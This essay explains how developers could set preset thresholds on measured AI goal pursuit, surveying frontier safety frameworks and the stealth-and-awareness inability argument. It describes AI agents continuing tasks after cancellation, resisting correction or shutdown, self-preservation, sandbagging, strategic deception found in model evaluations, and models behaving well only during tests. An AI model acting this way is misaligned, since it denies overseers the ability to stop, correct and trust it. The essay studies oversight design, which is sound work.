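# How to design goal-directedness tripwires for AI systems

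## What a goal-directedness tripwire is and why one might want it

A goal-directedness tripwire is a rule that the developer of an AI system writes before testing the system. Under the rule, if a measured rise in the system's coherent pursuit of goals crosses a set level, the developer must add monitoring, restrict what the system may do on its own, or stop deploying it. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains what a system does. Coherence is the degree to which the system pursues the same goal across runs, contexts and time.

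A goal-directedness tripwire combines two older ideas. The first is the if-then commitment from AI policy, in which a company promises in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have some dangerous property. The second is the argument in AI safety that advanced systems are dangerous because they pursue goals. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that arguments for catastrophic risk from AI often start from the goal-directed nature of agency. If those arguments are even partly right, it makes sense to monitor goal-directedness.

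### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire consists of a measure, a threshold and a response. The developer sets all three before anyone takes the measurement. The tripwire also needs a named person who has to act.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions, to manage software projects. Before each release, testers run the agent through 400 simulated projects, cancel the task halfway through each one, and record the share of runs in which the agent continues anyway. The current version does so in 2% of runs. In January the company sets the threshold at 8%. It commits in writing that if a version exceeds 8%, the head of safety must order within two days that a human approve every action the agent takes outside the test environment. In June, three weeks before launch, the new version scores 11%, and the head of safety gives the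 order.

The company set the threshold in January because by June it would have customers waiting and a strong incentive to treat 11% as unremarkable. The rule names a person because, if it bound only "the company", everyone could assume that somebody else was handling it.

The testers in this example watched what the agent did when left to choose, rather than testing what it could do. This tendency is usually called propensity, and most of the difficulty in designing these tripwires comes from measuring it.

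### What goal-directedness is not

People easily confuse goal-directedness with capability, which is what a system can do when someone makes it try. A weak chess program that loses to every club player still works toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, so it has plenty of goal-directedness and very little capability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which defines agency purely by observable behaviour, uses a chess program to make the point that goal-directedness requires no assumption about what the machine "wants". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists advanced capability and agentic planning (making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives) as separate properties that make a system worrying.

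Autonomy is how much a system may do without a person's approval, and a system can have a lot of it with hardly any goal-directedness. For example, a script might delete old files from a company's servers every night with nobody watching. If someone moves the folder that holds those files, the script fails because it doesn't search for the new location.

Misalignment concerns whether a system's goals are the ones people intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. By a strict definition, that system is misaligned even if it does little to promote green tea. A navigation program that keeps recalculating the fastest route its driver asked for is strongly goal-directed but well aligned.

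These distinctions matter because a developer can act on each property separately. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list several ways to reduce the risk from agents: narrow the system's knowledge to one domain, limit the actions it can take, or restrict it to short-horizon planning. The first lowers capability, the second lowers autonomy, and the third partly lowers goal-directedness.

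### If-then commitments and tripwire capabilities

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer making such a commitment agrees that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if they are not ready.

His worked example concerns weapons. Suppose a model could advise a malicious person who has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no real expertise, well enough to give that person a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Then the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to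 obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy nor store the model.

Tripwires appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year would get protections next year if they are right, while someone who thinks it will never come is agreeing to little more than a programme of tests. In the primer, Karnofsky doubts that voluntary commitments alone will keep risks low, and he thinks the format suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents.

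Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives X the name "tripwire capability". (In his usage the tripwire is the capability alone. In the design described here the word covers the measure, the threshold and the response together.) He asks five things of a good one:

- It should connect to a plausible threat.
- The mitigations should be hard, since a company can simply adopt easy ones straight away.
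- The potential damage should be very high. His rough bar is a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion.
- The description should be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could practically run.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

Of the six remaining candidates, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, one concerns cheap mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. Planning and the evasion of oversight, which are closest to goal-directedness, appear only in a closing list of further possibilities. Goal pursuit enters his scheme mainly through the mitigations. One of the hard mitigations that other tripwires would call for is "assurance against rogue AI", meaning a strong plan to avoid, detect or counter misaligned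 power-seeking.

Of Karnofsky's five tests, a goal-directedness tripwire would struggle most with the limit eval. For a weapons tripwire, one can at least describe the decisive experiment, which is to give amateurs the model and a harmless proxy task and see whether they succeed. Nobody has an equally clear picture of the decisive experiment for coherent pursuit of a goal, least of all a goal that nobody assigned. The other four tests are less of a problem. Goal-directedness connects to a threat model that many researchers take seriously, and Karnofsky himself counts the mitigation as hard. The damage estimate rests more on argument than on precedent, but that is also true of his AI-research tripwire. Timing is not an obstacle, for reasons given below.

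Experience with biology thresholds suggests caution about tripwires for goal-directedness, where it will probably be even harder to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the 2023 original as built on if-then commitments and says that preset capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. The new one relies more on public goals and regular risk reports.

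### From goal pursuit to harm

The case for watching goal-directedness in particular runs through a chain of conditions, and each of them can fail.

First, the system has to end up with a goal that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, people state the goal imprecisely, and the system satisfies it as written but not as intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but not in use. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* adds that a system whose goal has misgeneralised stays competent in the new environment. This makes misgeneralisation the worse of the two, because the system pursues the wrong goal capably.

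Second, the goal has to drive behaviour. Carlsmith stresses this in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), which sets out the conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power in ways its makers did not intend. A language model might be able to produce plans even if no planning process governs its own output.

Third, the system's later behaviour must carry out the plan it adopts now, which Carlsmith calls "adequate execution coherence". An earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, illustrates this with people who resolve to go to the gym and then don't. A system that adopts a harmful plan on Monday but has drifted to a contradictory priority by Tuesday will not carry out the plan, even if no safety team intervenes.

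The horizon also has to be long enough for a system to acquire power and resources and then use them. Power and resources are useful for a great many goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence, and this is the main reason to expect that a system with an odd but harmless-sounding objective would try to acquire them. Carlsmith observes that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from breaking into extra computers, but may not have time to do it and then use them.

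So harm by this route requires coherent pursuit, and a rise in coherent pursuit is a reason for attention before any harm has occurred. A little probability shows how much of a reason. Write *H* for the harm and *C* for the condition that the system pursues some goal coherently enough to cause it. If *H* cannot happen without *C*, then

P(*H*) ≤ P(*C*) and P(*H* | *C*) = P(*H*) / P(*C*).

The first formula implies that a low reading on a good measure puts an upper limit on this kind of risk. The second shows how much a high reading should raise the estimate of that risk. A developer who thought *C* had a 20% chance, and then learns that it holds, should multiply her estimate of *H* by five. If she was already 90% sure of *C*, she should multiply it by only about 1.1. Neither formula gives the initial probability of *H*, which could be one in ten or one in a million.

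Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on his list. If he is right, a tripwire set to detect the first appearance of goal pursuit would already have tripped. The tripwire therefore has to track increases in how long the pursuit lasts, how far it reaches beyond the task, and how well it survives a change of setting.

The claim that a tripwire gives early warning also has a weakness. Coherent pursuit of a goal logically comes before the harm, but the argument doesn't establish that it comes many months before. If coherence and capability increase together, the warning could be short.

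*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) calls coherent, goal-directed behaviour a key prerequisite for AI systems that pursue unintended goals. It recommends more research on measuring such behaviour in frontier models (the most advanced ones) in realistic environments, and suggests this could lead developers to add goal-directedness to their evaluations of models at ASL-3 and above. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's tiers of safeguards for increasingly capable models. In 2024 the suggestion applied to future models, but such models now exist, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

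The paper calls its work "quite preliminary" and says that reliable evaluations would take substantial further research. That caution is fair, given that it tests its own classifier only on toy problems and a small open language model. The paper supports the view that goal-directedness is worth measuring, but it doesn't give developers a number that should trigger a halt.

### Three objections

A company that sells agents can reply that its customers want goal-directedness, because they want an assistant that finishes the job after the first attempt fails. A tripwire on goal-directedness as such would therefore be triggered by every good release. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that tools will evolve towards agency because complex real-world tasks require a system to optimise on its own under uncertainty. Carlsmith gives examples of long-term work that people will want done, such as helping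 a company grow over five years or looking after a retirement portfolio.

Bengio and colleagues would answer that much of the benefit does not need agents. They propose a "Scientist AI", trained to explain the world and estimate probabilities instead of acting, which they expect would still speed up research. Carlsmith also thinks that systems without coherent planning or long horizons could do a great deal of useful work. They may be right, but this does little for a company that already sells agents. A more practical answer is that customers pay for an agent that persists at the task they assigned, within the permissions they gave, until they tell it to stop, not for one that carries on after they cancel. A designer can measure these two kinds of persistence separately and attach at most a mild response to the first. This only partly answers the objection, because training that makes an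 agent more persistent at assigned work might also make it more persistent at everything else, in which case the commercial pressure and the risk would rise together.

Another objection is that a goal-directed system may be aligned, in which case a tripwire would restrict it for being good at pursuing what we want. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that agency "isn't inherently risky" and that the danger comes from combining it with other capabilities. The navigation program, for example, is harmless.

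Bengio and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so as to avoid unwanted behaviour, and a misgeneralised goal looks correct in the tests that the developer runs. An undetected error in the goal would do more harm in a more goal-directed system, but how much more is disputed. Bengio and colleagues think that a small ambiguity in people's instructions can grow into a disaster under strong optimisation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* holds that slight misalignment is unsurprising, and that the argument for catastrophe needs misalignment in a much stronger sense. A rise in goal-directedness is alarming by itself on the first view, but on the second it is alarming only alongside evidence of a seriously bad goal. Until this is settled, it seems reasonable to let the tripwire's reading justify minor, reversible restrictions by itself, and to ask for further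 evidence before a long halt.

The last objection is that systems with no coherent goal also do harm. An agent can wipe a customer's records because it lost track of which folder it was in. Misuse doesn't require the model to have goals either. In Karnofsky's weapons example, the model gives advice that serves a person's goal.

A goal-directedness tripwire covers only one route to harm, and a developer needs capability tripwires and ordinary reliability testing for the others. It is worth having a separate tripwire for goal pursuit because goal pursuit changes what happens after people respond to a failure. When someone blocks a confused agent, the agent fails, or fails somewhere else at random. A system pursuing a goal tends to find another way around the block, so noticing a fault and patching it works less well. But a tripwire that hasn't fired gives no information about confused agents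 or malicious users, and a developer who cites it as general proof of safety is misusing it.

### What a trip can mean

These replies imply that a trip is only a reason to control the system more strictly while people find out why the reading rose. It doesn't show that the system is misaligned, because the measure tracks how steadily a system pursues goals rather than which goals it pursues.

A developer can respond sensibly to signs that a system is goal-directed without knowing whether its goals are good. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI aims at, from option control, which shapes what it is able to do. He compares an AI choosing whether to go rogue to an employee considering whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her choice depends on her scruples, but also on her chance of success, what happens if she fails, and how good her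 job is if she stays honest. Her employer can require a second signature on large payments without judging her character. Most responses to a tripwire (more monitoring, narrower permissions, a halt) are likewise forms of option control, and they make sense whether the system's goals are good or bad.

This also affects what counts as an error. A trip is a false positive if the system did not need the restriction. An aligned system may still have needed it if the developer had no way to show that its goals were good.

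The word "increase" still needs unpacking, since a designer might want to catch at least four different things under it:

- Persistence on an assigned task. The agent keeps working through more obstacles, or for longer, than its predecessor did.
- Action beyond the authorised scope. The agent uses accounts, machines or data that nobody gave it for the task. Carlsmith's coding agent with a use for extra computers would belong here if it had the time.
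- The same unassigned goal across contexts. Testers find the agent steering towards one outcome in unrelated settings where no instruction mentions it. Self-preservation is the example that most worries Bengio and colleagues, because so many other goals would give rise to it.
- Resistance to correction. The agent works against attempts to stop it, change its instructions or retrain it.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A more persistent agent is often just a better product. An agent may exceed its scope because somebody wrote the permissions badly. A recurring unassigned goal might be a harmless habit from training, such as steering every conversation towards a tidy summary, and an agent that ignores a stop order may have failed to parse it. Innocent explanations become less plausible further down the list, and less plausible still when several of these behaviours increase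 together. If persistence alone increases, the developer has probably built a more useful agent, but if resistance to correction increases with it, the agent has begun to persist against the people who are supposed to be able to stop it.

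## Triggers in existing AI safety frameworks

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which state the dangerous properties a company tests for and what it will do if it finds one. Most triggers in these frameworks concern weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. A few concern AI systems that might undermine human control, and these are the closest to a goal-directedness tripwire. Google DeepMind has had a trigger of this kind since February 2025 and has changed it twice.

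### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to give staff time to prepare. The first version (May 2024) had a risk domain called Autonomy. Version 2.0 (February 2025) removed that domain and moved most of the risk it covered into two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning reasoning about which intermediate steps would serve a goal.

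A model reaches Google DeepMind's Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness here means the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. The response is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) in high-stakes deployments. A model reaches Level 2 when the company can no longer detect or rule out the danger even with that monitoring. Google DeepMind specified no mitigation for Level 2 and listed the problem as future work.

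Both levels describe capabilities. Google DeepMind took no position on how likely a model is to turn against its operators, and it wanted a safety argument that would hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". This cautious choice spares the developer from having to measure what a model is inclined to do. However, a model can become much more persistent, or start to resist being switched off, without coming closer to Level 1, as long as its stealth and situational awareness stay the same.

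The wording also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the level applies once the developer finds that it can't rule out the model undermining control. But the developer hasn't specified what evidence is enough to rule this out, which makes the rule less strict.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) kept both definitions almost word for word but made them much less binding. The company now called the section "illustrative only" and attached no risk acceptance criteria to the levels, so reaching one would not by itself have determined whether a model could be released. It now said only that monitoring "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments.

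The company shifted its emphasis to its thresholds for machine learning research, which concern models that speed up or automate AI development. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post by three of its executives, explains that such models bring a risk of "undirected action" and that developers are likely to build them into their own research. Version 3.0 therefore required a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use) for any model at one of these thresholds, before large-scale internal use as well as before release. The post also describes the instrumental reasoning levels as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively". That would be a change in propensity, but the levels are defined only by what a model is able to do.

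Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, replaces the two levels with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. Tracked levels are a new tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The new level's definition is nearly the same as the old Level 1's. When a model reaches it, the company will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, covering both high-risk uses inside Google and public release. If an assessment finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, the company will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. Version 3.1 drops the old Level 2, and Google DeepMind expects misalignment to reach a severe scale at the research thresholds.

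These assessments may take a model's propensities into account. The company can accept a model at the tracked level if its mitigations have made the remaining risk acceptable, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that significant harm would require. A measure of goal-directedness would be natural evidence for the second judgement, but that judgement can only be a reason to accept a model. Suppose the project-management agent from the earlier example goes from continuing after its task is cancelled in 2% of runs to doing so in 11%. Google DeepMind would still deem the model's risk acceptable if it is below all of the framework's capability levels. At the tracked level, the 11% rate can count against accepting the model, but no rule specifies how much weight it should get.

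Google DeepMind has loosened other parts of its framework too. In version 2.0, it wrote that a response plan might pause deployment or further development until adequate mitigations were ready, and it named three internal councils that might review and approve such plans. Version 3.1 omits both the sentence about a pause and the councils' names, although external deployments of a model at one of the levels still need internal approval. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the response may now include updating the threshold, if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable.

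A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reviews the April changes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and welcomes the tracked levels as a way to manage risks earlier. The reviewer considers the stealth level arguably the most important one to get right, but calls its definition "notably vague" because it is unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached it. The reviewer also criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment.

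Google DeepMind could reply that a definition tied to particular tests becomes outdated, as its cyber evaluations show. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), earlier Gemini models solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in the original set, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it over the alert threshold. The company then ran a harder and more realistic set of 13, of which the model solved none from start to finish, and concluded that it had not reached the critical level. The harder set was probably the better test, but a tripwire depends on people agreeing beforehand which test counts, and a prose definition leaves that open until the results are in. A developer could keep the prose definition and specify, for each release, which tests and scores it will treat as meeting that definition.

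### The argument from inability

Behind the stealth and awareness levels stands an argument by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
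2. The model lacks at least one of the two.

If both premises hold, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. The advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require proof that the model is aligned. Phuong and colleagues applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro with sabotage of code, research and decisions in mind.

The mathematics is close to that of the earlier bound on harm from coherent goal pursuit. Write *H* for severe harm by scheming, *S* for sufficient stealth and *A* for sufficient awareness. If *H* requires both, then

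P(*H*) ≤ P(*S* and *A*) ≤ min(P(*S*), P(*A*)).

A developer who is 95% sure that the model lacks the stealth can therefore put the risk at no more than 5%, even if she knows nothing about its awareness. But that assumes the first premise is certain. If she gives it only an 80% chance of being true, the argument guarantees no more than

P(*H*) ≤ P(*S* and *A*) + P(premise 1 is false) ≤ 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25.

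The true risk could be far below 25%, but the argument is not enough to establish that. Doubt about the first premise therefore weakens it more here than doubt about the test results does.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) dispute that premise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Phuong and colleagues support it by analogy with employees: ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers respond with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes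 and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change made through a privileged channel, even though nobody was hiding anything.

The CrowdStrike case is the stronger counterexample, because the Knight Capital loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a bar for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, whereas a schemer must get a change of its own choosing past people who are looking for sabotage. But ordinary code review is mostly meant to catch mistakes, and a deliberate change that resembles a mistake may need little stealth to pass. The first premise looks like a plausible rule of thumb with at least one serious exception.

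On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues accept the test results and find moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in actual use. The tests are narrow, and nobody has shown that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The reviewers judge the argument by the standard of a deployment decision, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether Google DeepMind used it for one or meant it only as research. They also praise the company for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticise.

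The reviewers' most useful point for a tripwire is that the argument may stop being valid over time. Situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth make a product better, so the developer is working to remove the inability its argument depends on. The reviewers therefore want the developer to state in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A capability trigger marks the point at which a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is unable to undermine oversight. After that, the trigger is of little further use, since most later models will also be above the capability level. Two models that could both undermine oversight may differ greatly in whether they tend to, and a developer can only find that out by measuring propensity.

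### Gemini 3 Pro and its successors

The most complete public evaluation against the instrumental reasoning levels is Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The company used the tests that Phuong and colleagues had designed and gave the model up to 50 attempts at each. The model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and the company concluded that the model had reached neither level.

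In one of the awareness challenges, a setting in the agent's own configuration keeps its outputs too short for the task, and the agent can succeed only by noticing and changing the setting. In one of the stealth challenges, the agent handles customer-support tickets and could work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The testers give the agent an objective and see whether it can reach it, so a high score would show that a model can act covertly when given a task that rewards it, but not that it would do so unprompted.

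The testers used a slightly earlier version of the model, which the company judged similarly capable. It did notably better than the Gemini 2.5 models on two awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge. Fifteen challenges are a small sample, and although the company published its measure and its verdict, it doesn't state how many challenges a model would have to solve to reach Level 1.

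The same report describes outside evaluators' tests of whether Gemini 3 Pro would deceive users or developers about its actions, and whether it would sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it. The evaluators found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's experts agreed that this could affect users in rare situations. They considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

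The other finding is that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques in conversation more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a user reach a decision. Google DeepMind separately measured how well the models changed people's minds, and Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better at persuading the participants in a study of 610 people. The company bases the critical level mainly on effectiveness, so it responded to the increase in frequency only by promising to keep monitoring it.

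Both decisions are reasonable if the aim is to prevent severe harm from this particular model. A failed attempt does less damage than a successful one, and deception isn't the same as coherent pursuit of a goal. But the company measured a rise in propensity and had no rule for how large a rise should matter. If the next model had the same tendencies but was much stealthier, those tendencies would become important, and the developer would have had at least one release to prepare.

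Google has published less detail about later results. A Gemini model card archived by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company documents, lists both instrumental reasoning levels as not reached. The card appears to be for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google ran the framework tests on that model but published only a quick summary without the details. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still offered a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

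Outsiders can infer from a verdict of "not reached" that the rule did not require a response. To see whether a model is approaching the level that would require one, they would need each release's scores on the same tests. A tripwire defined by an increase depends even more on having these scores across releases.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) divides risks into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical. Research Categories have no such thresholds. They cover risks that OpenAI considers worth studying but that do not yet meet its criteria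 for tracking, which include measurability.

Long-range Autonomy is one of OpenAI's Research Categories. It concerns a model that could carry out a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack without a person directing it. A related category, Undermining Safeguards, covers such a model's ability and propensity to work against the controls placed on it. This is closer to resistance to correction than anything in Google DeepMind's levels, but OpenAI attached no measurement or threshold to it. Model autonomy was a tracked category with its own levels in the first version of the framework, from December 2023, so version 2 moved this kind of risk further from a binding trigger.

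OpenAI's measurability criterion is sensible, since a threshold on something nobody can measure would be arbitrary. But it also means that a risk triggers nothing until a good measure of it exists, which gives companies less reason to pay for one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published separate frameworks to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, according to the GovAI review. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model.

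The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. Using a capability to trigger an inquiry into goals makes some sense, because a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to act on a bad goal. But a highly goal-directed model that was not good at research would not have triggered one.

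Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is built around Risk Reports and took effect in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor article from that month, reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

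The argument for dropping the pledge is that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. But the strongest response now depends on competitors' progress, which no test of the model can measure. Even if every evaluator agreed that a model had become much more resistant to correction, a tripwire with this exception would stop development or not depending on how far behind the nearest competitor was. The exception also applies most often when the race is close, which is when companies have the least time to investigate a worrying result.

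The new policy compensates by letting a Risk Report weigh propensity evidence that doesn't fit any preset level. Anthropic has also committed to seek outside review of its reports under certain conditions, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed some of the company's risk reports. This should improve the quality of the company's judgements, but the policy still relies on judgement more than a tripwire would.

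xAI has used a numerical trigger based on propensity. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a deployment criterion for loss of control: a model had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise state as their beliefs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) likewise assesses the model's behaviour under the headings of malicious use and loss of control, apart from its tests of dangerous capabilities.

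The 2025 criterion had a measure, a threshold and a consequence, so it had the form of a tripwire, but it was a poor one for detecting goal-directedness. A model that lied in 49% of the cases would have passed, which is hard to defend as the limit of acceptable behaviour. Lying is also a weak sign of goal pursuit. A model may lie in response to pressure in the prompt, with no aim that lasts beyond the conversation, and a model that pursues a goal single-mindedly may have no need to lie. Still, the example shows that a company can write a propensity threshold into its policy without first settling what the model's true goals are.

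### The EU Code of Practice and a proposed ban

The European Union comes closer to naming goal-directedness than any of the companies. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

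The Code also lists model propensities that developers should consider when they identify risks, including goal-pursuing, harmful resistance to goal modification, and power-seeking. Signatories must define risk tiers and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities or other suitable metrics.

The Code allows a company to include a goal-directedness threshold in its framework but does not require one. Companies must consider propensities, but they need not base a tier on them. Nor does the Code specify how to measure goal pursuit. That was probably wise in 2025, when a mandatory score would have forced developers to adopt an untested measure, but it relies on companies to take the initiative when they have commercial reasons not to.

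Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues go much further in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that governments should prohibit developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and should control the resources needed to build them. These agents are systems designed to prefer plans that they expect to better serve a given goal over a long horizon. A sufficiently capable one, they argue, could recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over, so testing it would be either dangerous or uninformative. Regulators would instead estimate an agent's capability before it was built, from inputs such as the computing power used in training.

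This proposal focuses on goal pursuit more directly than the others do. Its trigger depends on how a system was designed and what went into it, not on how it behaves, so a model can't pass by behaving well during a test. The disadvantage is that it treats a well-aligned planner and a dangerous one alike. It may also be hard to apply to current agents, which usually begin as language models trained to predict text and then receive further training on tasks that take many steps. Someone would have to decide how much of that further training turns a language model into a long-term planning agent, and would probably want a behavioural measure to do so.

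If Cohen and colleagues are right, a behavioural tripwire becomes least reliable for the most capable systems, so a low reading from such a system should count for less than the same reading from a weak one. A high reading remains informative, because a model hiding its tendencies would lower its reading, and current models may still reveal a good deal. But their argument suggests that good behaviour in tests should never be the only reason for removing a restriction.

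### The triggers side by side

| Framework or proposal | Trigger | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Capability | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in high-stakes deployments |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Capability | None specified |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The same two levels, as illustrations | Capability | Possible monitoring at Level 1; no risk acceptance criteria |
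| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness level | Capability | Periodic risk assessments, which may consider propensities |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Long-range Autonomy | Capability | Research; no threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Undermining Safeguards | Capability and propensity | Research; no threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Judgement in regular Risk Reports | Can include both | Case by case; no pledge to pause without a significant lead |
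| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Dishonesty in half or more of MASK cases | Propensity | Model fails the deployment criterion |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines | Capability, with propensity optional | Further mitigation, or no release, if the risk is unacceptable |
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning agent above a capability limit | Design and training resources | Prohibition on building it |

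None of these triggers uses a goal-directedness score. The only numerical propensity threshold is for dishonesty, and the triggers closest to goal pursuit lack either a number or a binding response. The obvious place to add a score is after a capability trigger such as Google DeepMind's tracked level. Once a model reaches that trigger, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to undermine control, and has to argue about what it tends to do.

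## Choosing a measure of goal-directedness

A developer who has to argue about what a model tends to do needs a way to measure that tendency. Researchers have proposed several measures, based on different possible signs of goal pursuit: a goal predicts the system's actions well, its behaviour would be unlikely to occur by chance, it makes full use of its abilities, it keeps making the same mistakes, or its preferences are consistent with each other.

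A measure used for a tripwire has to meet more requirements than one used in a research paper. Testers must be able to run it on the agent that the company is about to release, in the few weeks before launch. The score must rise as goal pursuit increases, and the scale must leave room for further increases. Ideally, the measure also works when nobody knows the goal beforehand, because people worry most about goals that nobody assigned.

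### How well a goal predicts what the system does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with a certain amount of skill, and the other gives every available action the same probability. The score is how much more accurate the first prediction is than the second.

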